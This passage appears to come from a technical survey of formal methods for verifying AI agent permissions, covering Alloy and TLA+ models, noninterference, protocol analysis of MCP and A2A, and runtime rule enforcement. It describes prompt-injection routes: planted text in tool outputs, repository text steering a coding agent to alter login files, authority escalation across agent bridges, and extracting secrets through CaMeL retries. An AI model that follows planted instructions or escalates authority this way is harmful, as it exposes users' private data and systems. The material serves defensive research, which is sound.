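In their example, a user schedules an appointment at noon for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The agent notices a clash with a work meeting with Bob, and the user agrees to move the meeting to 3 PM. With no attacker involved, the agent then emails colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment. The either-or rule of Kolluri and colleagues would allow the email if the calendar counted as trusted, because nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it. Requiring both rules would block it.

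After a hazard analysis, Doshi and colleagues wrote two specifications. SPEC1 makes the details of an event private to its attendees, and anything derived from those details at least as private. It also forbids emails that contain data the recipient is not allowed to see. SPEC2 requires the agent to follow each update directly with one email to every attendee, which also rules out the useless solution of never sending email.

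One proposal is to enforce data-flow specifications outside the language model, using four kinds of rule. The rules block some flows, make others mandatory (such as the emails after an update), allow some without asking the user, and require the user's confirmation for the rest. For example, the agent could send private information only after the user confirms.

One formal model describes the steps of a run, the tools, and the messages between them, with secrecy and trust labels on each message. The predicate `private_leak` is true if private data reaches a tool not authorized to receive it. Confirmation and declassification must happen at certain points, such as before data goes to an untrusted sink.

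Without policies, Alloy quickly found counterexamples, including one in which private data ended up in an external email. With the policies and confirmation steps, it found none. It still found runs in which the agent moved an event and emailed the participants without leaking anything, so the policies had not simply blocked the agent's work.

Doshi and colleagues conclude that violations "cannot occur with the given tools", but Alloy searched only runs of limited length. They do not report the scope, the maximum number of steps or the running time, and the paper omits the text of the formal model, so readers cannot repeat the check from it. The missing bounds probably matter little for the leak, which takes only two calls, but they matter more for SPEC2, because an update to a meeting with 12 attendees requires 12 emails and Alloy's default limit of 10 steps would exclude that case. The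 paper gives no separate result for SPEC2 and describes no running enforcement point, which the researchers planned to build next.

### A smaller version in Alloy

A much cruder formal model can show the central problem. It includes only the order of the calls and treats any email sent after a listing call as a leak.

```
abstract sig Tool {}
one sig ListEvents, UpdateEvent, SendEmail extends Tool {}
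one sig Agent { var call: Tool }

pred leak {
  Agent.call = SendEmail and once (Agent.call = ListEvents)
}

pred reschedule {
  Agent.call = ListEvents ; Agent.call = UpdateEvent ; Agent.call = SendEmail
}

check { always not leak } for 3 but 5 steps
run { reschedule } for 3 but 5 steps
```

The field `call` holds the agent's current tool call and can change at every step. No fact restricts it, so the language model may make any call. The semicolons mean "and, in the next step".

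Here `check` finds a leak in two calls, where the agent lists the events and then sends an email. With three tools, there are 3⁵ = 243 sequences of five calls, and in 131 of them an email follows a listing. Limiting the number of emails would not help, since one is enough to cause a leak.

The obvious repair is to ban email after listing:

```
fact NoEmailAfterListing {
  always (Agent.call = SendEmail implies not once (Agent.call = ListEvents))
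}
```

Now `check` finds no leak, but `run` also finds no way to reschedule a meeting. If the designers add SPEC2 too, the agent cannot even update an event after reading the calendar, because the update would require an email that the ban forbids.

There are two ways to protect privacy and still allow the useful task. One is to have the user read and approve the next email. The other is to label each value separately, so that an email to Bob can include the title and new time of his own meeting but not the title of the appointment.

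| Rule for email after listing | Does `check` find a leak? | Can the agent reschedule and notify? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, in two calls | Yes |
| Banned | No | No |
| User approves each email | Only if approved emails count as leaks | Yes |
| Only values the recipient may read | No | Yes |

The last two rows need a more detailed formal model. If the user approves emails, the engineer has to add the approval step to `reschedule` and decide whether this step breaks the requirement in SPEC2 that emails directly follow an update. The check can then show that no email skips the approval, but not that the user will notice the diagnosis in the third paragraph.

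Labels on values work only if the agent assembles the email from variables, as in CaMeL or Fides. If the language model has read the private title, it can put the title into any text it writes. A calendar agent would therefore have to hide private values from the model as well as untrusted ones, though Costa and colleagues hid only untrusted values in their tests.

An engineer could check 243 sequences with a short loop, but there are far more once we distinguish calls by their contents. Suppose the agent can update either of two events, or email any subset of four values to any of three people. With the one listing call, that makes 1 + 2 + 3 × 16 = 51 different calls and about 345 million sequences of five.

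A more detailed formal model also shows problems that are not visible in the three calls alone. On most shared calendars, attendees see any change to an event, so the agent could reveal the diagnosis by writing it into the description of Bob's meeting. This makes `update_event` a sink too, but SPEC1 restricts only `send_email`, so checking SPEC1 alone would miss this leak. The new meeting time, 3 PM, is itself private under SPEC1 until the user confirms that Bob may know it, because the agent chose it by looking at private appointments.

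### When the choice to send is the leak

Suppose the user confirms the new time, and the email says only that the meeting has moved to 3 PM. Bob is allowed to read all of it, but he can also infer that something came up at noon, because there would have been no email without the appointment.

Noninterference is the property that rules out such inferences. It requires that changing the secret data, and nothing else, never changes what outsiders can observe. For any two runs *r* and *s*:

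publicInputs(*r*) = publicInputs(*s*) ⇒ publicOutputs(*r*) = publicOutputs(*s*)

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) contrasts noninterference with the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading a file. A single run can break that rule, but it takes more than one run to show a violation of noninterference, because Bob's email reveals something only in comparison with a run that has no appointment and no email. Noninterference is therefore a hyperproperty, the paper's term for a property that depends on a whole set of runs, and not an invariant.

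Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, show how to check many of them with the existing TLA+ tools. The engineer writes a new formal model in which two copies of the system run side by side, so that each of its runs represents a pair of runs of the original. Wayne's *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties* gives complete code for a small example. For the calendar agent, the main lines would be:

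```
Run1 == INSTANCE Calendar WITH private <- private1, sent <- sent1, done <- done1
Run2 == INSTANCE Calendar WITH private <- private2, sent <- sent2, done <- done2

SameEmails == (done1 /\ done2) => (sent1 = sent2)
```

Each `INSTANCE` line makes a copy with its own variables. The copies start with different private appointments but are otherwise identical. `SameEmails` is an ordinary invariant of the pair, and it requires that the two copies have sent the same emails once both have finished. The search becomes much larger because 243 sequences of calls make 243² = 59,049 pairs.

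Under the assumption that the language model may do anything, one copy may send an email while the other does not, and TLC will report a violation even when neither has read anything private. The engineer can avoid this false alarm by making the copies choose the same call while their contexts are identical. After the agent lists the events, the contexts differ, so the choices may differ too. Any later email can then break the property, so the only safe rule is the ban that made the agent useless.

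Costa and colleagues reject noninterference as too restrictive for the same reason. Fides guarantees a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which covers secret data that flows directly into a call but not what outsiders can infer from the agent's choice of calls.

Another way to weaken noninterference is to require only that the same outputs are possible whatever the secret is. Clarkson and Schneider show why this is dangerous. For example, a system that may output any of 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit meets this requirement, because both 0 and 1 are always possible. But a programmer could implement the system so that it always outputs the secret bit, which would leak the secret.

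A formal model of an agent would pass this weaker test for the same reason. A language model that may do anything could send any email after reading any calendar, so the set of possible emails does not depend on the secret. But a real language model makes particular choices, which may well depend on the secret. Ordinary invariants do not have this weakness, because if no permitted run breaks an invariant, no run that a real language model produces can break it either. According to Lamport and Schneider, the same holds for properties such as `SameEmails` that compare every pair of runs.

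Even a system that tries to track choices can miss some. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found such a gap in CaMeL. It correctly blocks a program that emails a stranger if the user's bank balance is above a threshold, because the decision depends on a secret. But it allows an indirect version, which looks roughly like this:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
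if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(to=stranger, body="hello")
```

CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if the program actually changes it in a step that depends on a secret. When the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false and the program skips the change to `rich`, so `rich` stays true and public, and the email goes out to the stranger. When the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and the stranger gets nothing.

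Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents that closes this kind of gap. For example, it stops a run when a step that depends on a secret is about to add to a public conversation with the language model. Stopping can reveal one bit, which their definition of noninterference allows. CaMeL also reveals a bit when it blocks a call, but Python code that CaMeL doesn't track then retries the program, and an attacker can use the retries to extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

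A Lean proof establishes noninterference for every program written in LLMbda, including agents that write and run their own code. Unlike a bounded search, the proof covers runs of any length. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an LLMbda agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks. Turning those checks on halved the number CaMeL completed. The LLMbda agent resisted the prompt injection attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

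Practical agents need exceptions to noninterference, and LLMbda requires the programmer to write each one as an explicit instruction that a reviewer can find. An exception for trust leaves the secrecy guarantee intact, and vice versa. The calendar agent would need an exception for secrecy, because telling Bob the new time would reveal that the user is no longer free at noon.

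## Agent communication protocols checked in TLA+

A secrecy label protects a file only if every program that handles the file respects the label. Agents now use shared protocols to pass data and tasks to tools and agents at other companies, so part of an agent's permission design is in protocol documents that its owner did not write. Zheng and colleagues built AgentThread to check five of these protocols in TLA+.

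MCP connects agents to tools, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets an agent delegate tasks to other agents. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) lets agents prove their identity to each other. The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) covers how agent sessions start, pause and resume. The Agent Client Protocol connects coding agents to code editors.

### From protocol text to tests

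AgentThread works in five steps:

1. People collect the protocol's documentation, data formats, examples and official software. If these disagree, the documentation takes precedence.
2. A partly automatic extractor picks out every clause that affects behavior or security. It records whom the clause applies to, how binding it is and where it appears. MCP yielded 37 clauses and A2A 17.
3. The clauses become typed records, which are forms with fixed fields. The record for a step lists who acts, what must be true beforehand and what changes. Other records hold the properties to check.
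4. A compiler translates the records into TLA+, and TLC checks each invariant in a separate run. TLC stops at the first violation, so a single run for all the invariants would reveal only one failure.
5. Hand-written adapters turn the steps of a counterexample into calls to the protocol's software development kit (SDK), the library that developers build on. AgentThread then checks whether the real software breaks the invariant too.

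Each step in the formal model has a known origin. In the Snyk attack, for example, the agent reads a local file after loading a web page. AgentThread marks this step "not specified" because no MCP clause permits or forbids it. AgentThread also separates the attacker's steps from the protocol's, so a reader can see whether a counterexample depends on an attacker.

Protocol documents often allow more than one reading. Suppose a protocol closes a session "when the client disconnects" but does not explain whether a brief network failure counts. AgentThread turns such a clause into a nondeterministic choice, which means that the formal model allows both readings. In simplified TLA+:

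```
ConnectionDrops(s) ==
  /\ session[s] = "open"
  /\ \/ session' = [session EXCEPT ![s] = "closed"]
     \/ UNCHANGED session
  /\ UNCHANGED credential
```

TLC explores both branches. If it finds no counterexample, the property holds under either reading, within the model's bounds. If a counterexample appears under only one reading, the document needs clarifying, but the software may be safe. Zheng and colleagues put these cases in a separate category. Bagheri and colleagues used the same approach when Google's documentation left out what happens to permissions after a user uninstalls an Android app.

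### Requirements, recommendations and added checks

Zheng and colleagues wrote 11 checks, which cover matters such as identity, user consent, audit logs and limits on delegation. They did not take all of these from the protocols, so a failure can mean three quite different things:

| What the protocol's text contains | What a failed check means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement (MUST) | The software breaks the standard | MCP servers must sanitize tool outputs |
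| A recommendation (SHOULD) | The software or design misses a recommended safeguard | MCP credentials should expire |
| Nothing | The protocol lacks a rule that Zheng and colleagues think it needs | A2A does not limit re-delegation |

Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) gives words such as "must" their formal meaning only when they are capitalized. Its rule that hosts must obtain the user's consent before any tool call uses a lowercase "must", so it is not a formal requirement. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025) only recommends, with a capitalized "SHOULD", that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat missing consent in MCP as a missed recommendation.

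The clearest violation they found is of the requirement to sanitize tool outputs. They sent five texts with planted instructions through the MCP SDK, and all five came out unchanged. It is debatable whether the SDK therefore breaks the standard, because the requirement applies to servers, and a server's developer could sanitize the text before giving it to the SDK. Their tests of three official example servers are better evidence. The web-fetching server let through all five planted texts, and the database and code repository servers each let through all three they were given. However, the requirement may be impossible to meet fully, because the MCP page does not define "sanitize" and nobody has a filter that reliably removes instructions from ordinary text.

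### Results for single protocols

Of the 55 combinations of eleven checks and five protocols, 35 failed, 10 passed and 10 did not apply. Tests on real software confirmed 12 of the 35 failures. MCP failed all ten checks that applied to it. All five protocols failed the checks on user consent, audit logs, revoking credentials and behaving safely after an error.

The flaw that Zheng and colleagues consider most severe is in the Agent Client Protocol, which lets a coding agent write files but does not restrict where. Text planted in a code repository could therefore lead the agent to change files outside the project. An earlier version of the work, *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), gives the example of the file that lists who may log in to the machine remotely. An attacker who gets a line added to that file can then log in.

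The count of 35 failures includes more than TLC counterexamples. For the five single-protocol formal models, TLC found counterexamples to only 24 invariants. For MCP, it found them for seven of nine invariants, although the main results show ten failures. Three of the 35 failures concern composition and probably come from the combined formal models described below. Some of the others may rest on the protocol's text alone. The count of 12 confirmed failures is also uncertain and may be too low, because the paper's summary of its software tests lists confirmed failures in ANP and the Agent Client Protocol that the main results show as unconfirmed.

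### A credential that outlives its session

In the first counterexample, a client opens an MCP session and later closes it, but its credential remains valid. This breaks an invariant that Zheng and Zhang state as follows, for every session *s*:

session_state[*s*] = "CLOSED" ⇒ credentials[*s*] = "REVOKED"

The counterexample involves no attacker, but someone who stole the credential could use it after the user thought the session was over. It goes against MCP's recommendation that credentials expire, but MCP did not require them to. Some designers would also reject the invariant because keeping the credential after the session saves the user from logging in again.

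This counterexample is out of date. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project removed sessions from the protocol in July 2026, so the invariant no longer refers to anything. A server that needs to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now gives the agent a handle, a string that the agent sends back with later calls.

Lifetime matters for handles too, because they outlive any single connection. The current Model Context Protocol documentation advises servers to check on every call whether the caller may use the handle. On a server without a login, anyone who holds a handle can use it, so the documentation advises giving such handles a limited lifetime. This advice is not binding. An engineer updating the formal model could replace the old invariant with one requiring that no one can use a handle after losing access to the data behind it.

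### A capability passed on too far

The second counterexample concerns A2A. Zheng and Zhang require that whatever agent *A* delegates to agent *B* was in *A*'s original grant:

delegation[*A*][*B*] ⊆ original_caps[*A*]

Suppose a company allows agent A to read customer records but not agents B and C. A delegates this capability to B, which the invariant permits. B, under an attacker's control, then delegates it to C. This breaks the invariant because B's original grant did not include reading customer records. It doesn't violate any A2A requirement, since A2A has no rule about how far agents may pass on a capability.

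The formula is stricter than its aim, which Zheng and Zhang describe as preventing re-delegation from increasing authority. It stops B from ever passing on a capability it received, even if A allows it, although C would end up with no more authority than A had. To let agents use subcontractors, an engineer would have to record who may re-delegate what and check delegations against that record.

### Authority that grows across a bridge

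Zheng and colleagues study two protocols together by combining the protocols' records and adding a bridge, the program that carries data from one to the other. Each bridge has a fixed list of rights, such as adding text to the agent's context or reading files, so a counterexample also shows which right made it possible.

The third counterexample uses a bridge between MCP and A2A:

1. An MCP tool returns text that contains planted instructions.
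2. The agent that coordinates the work takes this text into its context.
3. The coordinating agent gives another agent, through A2A, more authority than that agent's original grant.

Checking the two protocols separately would reveal the unsanitized text in MCP and the lack of limits on delegation in A2A. The combined formal model also includes the connection between them, through which text from a stranger increases an agent's authority. Neither protocol's audit log would cover the whole sequence, because the bridge between the protocols is outside both.

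AgentThread checked eight combinations of this kind:

| Combination | Checks | Failed | Example of a failure | Tests on real software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | Tool output increases an agent's authority | None |
| Chain of MCP servers | 7 | 5 | Planted text passes through a trusted server | 4 |
| MCP and ACP | 4 | 3 | A request avoids the user's approval | None |
| A2A and ACP | 5 | 3 | The protocols' rules on authority do not match | None |
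| Two A2A networks | 4 | 2 | Authority grows when a task crosses networks | None |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | Planted text leads to a change in local files | 5 |
| ANP and MCP | 4 | 3 | A sender with a verified identity passes on planted text | None |
| ANP and A2A | 4 | 3 | An agent with a verified identity delegates too much | None |
| Total | 43 | 30 | | 9 |

### How far the evidence goes

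The failure rate of 30 in 43 is a poor measure of how dangerous these protocols are in practice. Twelve of the 43 checks are positive controls, which a reasonable bridge should pass, such as a check that it does not invent a login. Zheng and colleagues do not report how many of these failed. If none did, the protocols failed 30 of the other 31 checks. In the earlier version, they failed 20 of 21. Such a high rate is unsurprising because the documents contain almost no rules about bridges and the formal model includes an attacker who exploits that gap. The counterexamples are more useful than the rate because they show which steps an attack needs and where a rule could stop it.

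The researchers chose both the properties and the attacker, so a critic could object that they found what they were looking for. Zheng and Zhang anticipate this objection and answer that they label every property to show whether the protocol requires it, and that they keep the attacker's steps separate from the protocol's. Zheng and colleagues add that they report only broken MUST requirements as violations of a standard. This addresses the concern that other failures might be mislabelled as violations, but they do not break down the 35 failures by label, so readers cannot tell how many broke a MUST requirement.

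TLC checked only small cases, with at most 12 operations. The MCP model had three sessions, three tools and eight messages, and the A2A model had four agents and three capabilities. Zheng and colleagues argue that these sizes are enough for the attacks they report, and that larger ones would mostly add equivalent orderings of the same steps. This is a good defense of the counterexamples, which remain valid at any larger size, but it does not support the checks that passed, because some bugs take more steps to appear. For example, a limit of 12 operations would probably have hidden the bug in Amazon's DynamoDB that took 35 steps to reach.

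They combined only two protocols at a time because a third would greatly enlarge the search and make it harder to see which bridge caused a failure. But some flaws may appear only when three protocols are combined. In the earlier delegation design, a rule that worked for two agents failed when a third collected tools from both, and the same could happen with protocols.

AgentThread tested only two of the eight combinations on real software. For MCP with the Agent Client Protocol, four of the five tests were source code inspections, and the fifth was an attack that succeeded. The MCP and A2A counterexample exists only in the formal model, because the researchers had no production bridge to test. A real coordinating agent might have an enforcement point that blocks the third step.

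Extracting the formal model from the text may be the least reliable step. In March 2026, Zheng and Zhang described ANP as the "Agent Negotiation Protocol", an immature white paper with a minimal message format. Three months later, Zheng and colleagues called it the Agent Network Protocol, credited it with the strongest built-in security of the five protocols, and passed its message format. They acknowledge that a formal model can introduce behavior the protocol does not have, and they have a category for the resulting false alarms, but do not report how many they found.

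*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common these errors are. The researchers used language models to turn the A2A specification into a diagram of 37 states and 76 transitions, and then to search it for attacks. They assumed that everyone follows every requirement and recommendation and turns on every optional safeguard. They counted a finding only if it violated a security goal stated in the specification, which left less room for their own preferences. After an automated review, they checked the 15 distinct candidates that remained by hand and rejected four because existing rules already prevented the attack.

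One of the 11 confirmed flaws lets any logged-in A2A client that knows the identifier of another client's conversation add a task to it and receive an answer based on its history. Another flaw arises in chains of delegation, where each agent can verify only the agent that called it. An agent in the middle can therefore collect credentials without later agents knowing who made the original request.

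A2A had passed AgentThread's checks on identity and on agents' claims about their capabilities, but Lotfi and colleagues found flaws in both areas. The results may differ partly because Lotfi and colleagues studied a newer version of A2A. The two teams may also have checked different properties. For example, a signature can prove which agent made a claim without proving that the claim is true, and an agent can verify its caller without learning who started the task. Readers therefore need to know the exact invariant to interpret a pass on "identity".

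Lotfi and colleagues did not use a model checker for the search, so they may have missed attacks that their diagram allows. But one complete run cost about $41, and a person verified each finding in 15 minutes or less, so a team could repeat the analysis whenever a protocol changes.

### Rules that nobody is responsible for

Zheng and colleagues also recorded who is responsible for each security control and whether the SDK enforces it. They made 35 records for four protocols and found 32 gaps. In 18 of these, the documentation makes someone responsible but the SDK has no mechanism for it. Only one security control, ANP's identity check, had both a responsible party and working enforcement. The other controls that worked concerned message formats and the stages of a session. No protocol makes anyone responsible for securing a bridge.

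These gaps make composition flaws hard to report and fix. Unlike a bug in a file server, a flaw in a combination, such as the one in the Snyk attack, has no single maintainer to report it to. Zheng and colleagues want future protocols to state rules for how they can be combined and to name who enforces those rules.

A protocol can only do part of this, because its designers don't know which tools a user will connect or which flows the user wants. The host's developer is better placed because every connection passes through the host. A team can turn a failed composition check into a property its own design must satisfy, such as "text from an MCP tool never increases another agent's authority", and enforce it at the host's enforcement point.

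### TraceFix and the difference between deadlock and permission

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses TLC counterexamples to automatically repair designs for how several agents coordinate their work. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads a task description and lists the agents, the resources they share and the channels through which they may send messages. It then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation that resembles ordinary program code and translates into TLA+. If TLC finds a counterexample, the language model revises the steps and TLC checks them again, until TLC finds none.

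In one task, seven agents write a survey paper. In the first design, a data analyst answered one request from each researcher and then stopped. TLC found a 97-step sequence in which a reviewer asked a researcher for changes and the researcher sent a second request to the analyst, which had already stopped. The researcher, reviewer and editor then waited forever. This is a deadlock, a state in which no agent can continue. After two repairs, TLC searched 7.7 million states without finding another problem.

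The researchers wrote 48 tasks in 16 families, including software development, medical consultation and manufacturing. Thirty designs passed TLC on the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. For the 16 hardest tasks, only four designs passed on the first attempt. Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 were for deadlocks. Five followed TLC searches that took too long, and some of those repairs simplified the design so much that it lost behavior the task needed.

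Xia and colleagues then ran agents with these designs, using two small versions of GPT-5. To measure the effect of the repairs, they compared designs that had passed TLC with designs that had failed, in 270 runs across 15 tasks. Agents deadlocked or repeated steps without progress in 31.1% of runs with the failed designs and 14.1% of runs with the passing ones. Agents still got stuck with passing designs because the monitoring software blocked undeclared channels and resources but did not enforce the order of steps.

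A larger comparison of 3,456 runs tested different ways of enforcing the same designs. With the larger of the two language models, monitored agents finished every objective in 81.5% of runs and got stuck in 8.8%. With a stricter program that handled all the messages and locks itself, agents got stuck in only 4.5% of runs, but they finished every objective in only 44.7% because they could not adapt when a tool failed. Agents that coordinated only by chatting finished every objective in 29.3%.

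These results do not show that the same loop would produce safe permissions. TLC can detect a deadlock without labels or a stated property because a deadlock is an unfinished state with no next step, but it needs both to detect a leak. TraceFix checks that agents do not wait forever, use a locked resource at the same time, or finish with locks still held or messages unread. A design could pass these checks even if a medical agent sent a patient's records to the wrong colleague over a declared channel in every run.

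If an enforcement point blocks an email that another agent is waiting for, that agent may wait forever. A repair that gives the agent another way to get the information may reopen the leak that the block prevented. TraceFix limits this risk by keeping the channels and shared resources fixed while the language model changes the agents' steps. But a repair can still change what an agent sends over an existing channel, so TLC would have to check the permission property again after every repair.

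## Rules on the order and number of calls, and changes to those rules

Whether a tool call is acceptable often depends on earlier calls. A customer-service agent may read an order only after confirming who the customer is. A calendar agent must notify the attendees after every update, and an agent that delivers a report may send it at most once. A rule that checks only a call's name and arguments cannot express these requirements, because the same call can be acceptable at one point in a run and unacceptable at another.

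### Four temporal operators

Temporal logic treats a run as a sequence of calls and describes when things happen in it. Four operators are enough for these rules:

| Operator | Meaning | Example | The example in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| G *p* | *p* holds from now on | G ¬delete | The agent never deletes anything |
| F *p* | *p* holds now or later | G (update → F notify) | A notification follows every update |
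| *p* W *q* | *p* holds until *q* does, or forever if *q* never does | ¬read W authenticate | No reading before authentication |
| X *p* | There is a next step, and *p* holds there | G (send → ¬X F send) | No second send |

G, F and X correspond to Alloy's `always`, `eventually` and `after`.

These formulas allow more than they seem to. An agent that has authenticated one customer may then read every customer's orders. A single notification at the end of a run satisfies the rule for ten updates, because it comes after all of them. To close these gaps, the engineer has to connect the arguments of one call to those of another.

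Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, do this in Agent-C, a system that enforces temporal rules while an agent runs. One of their rules for an online shop says, in simplified notation:

∀*t*: call(*t*) = get_order(*o*) ⇒ ∃*t′* < *t*: call(*t′*) = find_user(*email*) ∧ result(*t′*) = owner(*o*)

The paper's example rule lets the agent open order *o* only if it has already looked up a user by email and that user owns the order. The shop's written policy also lets customers identify themselves by name and zip code. The rule omits this option, so on its own it would prevent the agent from opening those customers' orders.

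### Enforcing the rules call by call

An enforcement point has a record of only the calls made so far. That is enough to enforce "authenticate before reading", because an agent that hasn't authenticated violates the rule as soon as it proposes a read. A missing notification doesn't yet violate "notify after every update", because the agent could still send it later, so *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks rules of this kind only after the run has ended. To enforce such a rule during the run, an engineer can set a deadline, such as two calls after the update. When the deadline arrives, the enforcement point can block every call except the notification, but it can't make the agent send it.

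Agent-C adds each proposed call to the record of the run and uses Z3 to check whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, it discards the call and has the language model generate another. When the agent tries to stop, Agent-C checks whether a required call is still missing and, if so, ends the run with an error.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule, first without Agent-C and then with it.

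| Language model | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5 → 80.5 | 42.0 → 43.5 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 → 73.6 | 38.0 → 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5 → 53.3 | 17.3 → 35.8 |

The tests of Agent-C also include 17 specially written retail cases in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 13 of them and did what the customer wanted in five. With Agent-C, no agent broke a rule in any test.

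That perfect record follows from the design, since Agent-C blocks anything that breaks its rules. The gains in completed tasks are more informative, but they also depend on the scoring, which gave an unguarded agent zero for a task if it broke a rule while completing it. The checks also made runs slower, raising the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

Elkoussy and Perez measured how well agents follow a procedure. They gave seven language models 12 kinds of workflow, with loops and branches. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names like `tool_a`. Each run got a compliance score from 0 to 1, the weighted share of rules it satisfied. Each model did 360 runs per setting.

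In one setting, the software blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it. This raised the average scores of five language models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87, and slightly lowered the scores of the two that had done best without it. A stricter setting ended the run after repeated violations, and three language models scored lower under it than with no enforcement. Elkoussy and Perez also point out that stopping an agent can itself do damage, for example by leaving a transaction half finished.

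Agent-C and AgentLTL define "before" differently. In Agent-C, a rule that authentication comes before reading has no effect on a run that reads nothing. AgentLTL's `Before(authenticate, read)` is false for such a run because it requires both calls to happen. Copying a rule from one system to the other could therefore change its meaning.

### What an advance check adds

Suppose a shop has two rules. The agent must authenticate the customer before reading an order, and it must read the order before authenticating, so that it can compare the email addresses:

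¬read W authenticate
¬authenticate W read

Together, the two rules prevent the agent from ever doing either. An enforcement point would apply both correctly and block every attempt. Agent-C would not report a contradiction, because the agent can always comply by stopping without doing anything. An engineer who uses Alloy's `run` command to look for a completed read will find none, and can fix the rules before any customer encounters the problem.

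An advance check can also show that a rule is missing. Enforcement applies only the existing rules, so if none limits the total refunded, John's ten refunds of $499 all go through. A search can test the rules against a separate property, such as a limit on the total, and return a sequence of refunds that exceeds that limit.

Checking in advance can also reduce the computation needed for enforcement. Agent-C runs Z3 while the agent works, whereas ActGov, the system by Zhang and colleagues, runs it only beforehand. ActGov can do this because it reduces the history of a run to a few records, such as whether the agent still needs an approval from the user. Z3 checks every combination of record values, but not the sequences of calls that lead to them. If the code that updates a record fails to show that an approval is still needed, this check will not detect the error.

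### Comparing two versions of a policy

Fixing one problem in a policy can cause others. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes an administrator who quickly edits a policy after someone else notices sensitive information on the company's public web page. The page no longer shows the information, but the administrator doesn't know what else the edit changed. The paper's tool, the original version of Margrave, compares the old and new policies and lists every request whose decision differs between them. Fisler and colleagues call this change-impact analysis.

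Margrave's comparison of the old and new policies is useful because nobody has to state a property first. In the Margrave paper's example, a university lets faculty assign grades and then adds teaching assistants, who should handle only internal grades. A careless edit gives the assistants all the rights of faculty. Margrave lists eight kinds of request that the edit newly permits, and four of them involve external grades. An administrator who knows that assistants shouldn't handle external grades will see the mistake at once. After a correct edit, the list contains only requests by assistants involving internal grades.

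Margrave represents each policy as a decision diagram, a compact chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a decision. Each property check on this example took at most 10 milliseconds, and the comparisons were similarly fast. The current version can also return one concrete case. In an example from Racket's documentation, two conference policies differ on whether reviewers may read a paper they are assigned to but have a conflict of interest with.

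For an agent, the policy may change in the middle of a task. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a policy for each task and proposes updates as the agent learns more. An SMT solver then decides whether an update needs approval. For each tool, it looks for arguments *v* that only the new policy allows:

∃*v*: Allowed_new(*v*) ∧ ¬Allowed_old(*v*)

If a policy update allows no new calls to any tool, it only narrows the policy, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the update widens the policy and needs approval, even if it also removes some permissions.

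Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be sent on Slack, a messaging service. The next policy adds tools for reading email and posting to Slack, so it needs approval. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, an update that limits messages to that name takes effect automatically. If planted text in one of the emails leads the language model to propose adding `send_email`, the solver classifies this as widening, whatever the reason for the proposal.

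Progent reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, but this result is weak evidence of how much the solver helps. Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approves every request, so the approval step stopped nothing. The policy written at the start of each task alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. The solver's benefit depends on who approves the requests, and only 6% of updates needed approval.

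Automatic narrowing could also let an attacker stop the agent from finishing its task, though the attacker would gain no new access. Planted text could lead the language model to remove a permission that the task needs, and Progent would apply this update without asking anyone.

Margrave and Progent both compare two policies by the individual calls each allows. *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2006) extended this kind of analysis to environments that change over time, again using temporal logic. Calls that use up permissions pose a further problem.

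### A wider permission that blocks legitimate work

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe an agent that may delete two objects, A and B, once each. Its policy has two grants, and each is good for one deletion:

1. Delete B.
2. Delete A.

For each call, the enforcement point goes down the list and uses the first grant that fits and has not run out. Someone then widens the first grant:

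1. Delete A or B.
2. Delete A.

| Calls | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Allowed. A uses grant 2 and B uses grant 1. | B blocked. A has used grant 1, and grant 2 does not cover B. |
| B, then A | Allowed | Allowed |
| A, then A | Second call blocked | Allowed. The calls use grant 1, then grant 2. |

The edit only adds a permission, but it blocks a legitimate sequence and lets the agent delete A twice. Ordinary tests could easily miss both effects, since each deletion still works on its own and so does deleting B and then A. Comparing single calls would show no difference, because both policies allow the agent to delete either A or B first.

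Choosing grants more cleverly does not solve this in general. Suppose one grant covers A or B, another covers A or C, and the agent first deletes A. The enforcement point will have to block B later if it uses the first grant, or C if it uses the second, and it can't know which the agent will need. According to Shivakumar and colleagues, Barth and Mitchell proved this in 2006 for digital media licenses. With the widened policy above, even a perfect choice of grants would let the agent delete A twice, because both grants cover A.

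### Safety and preservation

Shivakumar and colleagues therefore ask two separate questions about a change. Safety means that the new policy allows no forbidden sequence. Preservation means that every sequence the old policy allowed still works:

- Safety: Allowed(new) ∩ Forbidden = ∅
- Preservation: Allowed(old) ⊆ Allowed(new)

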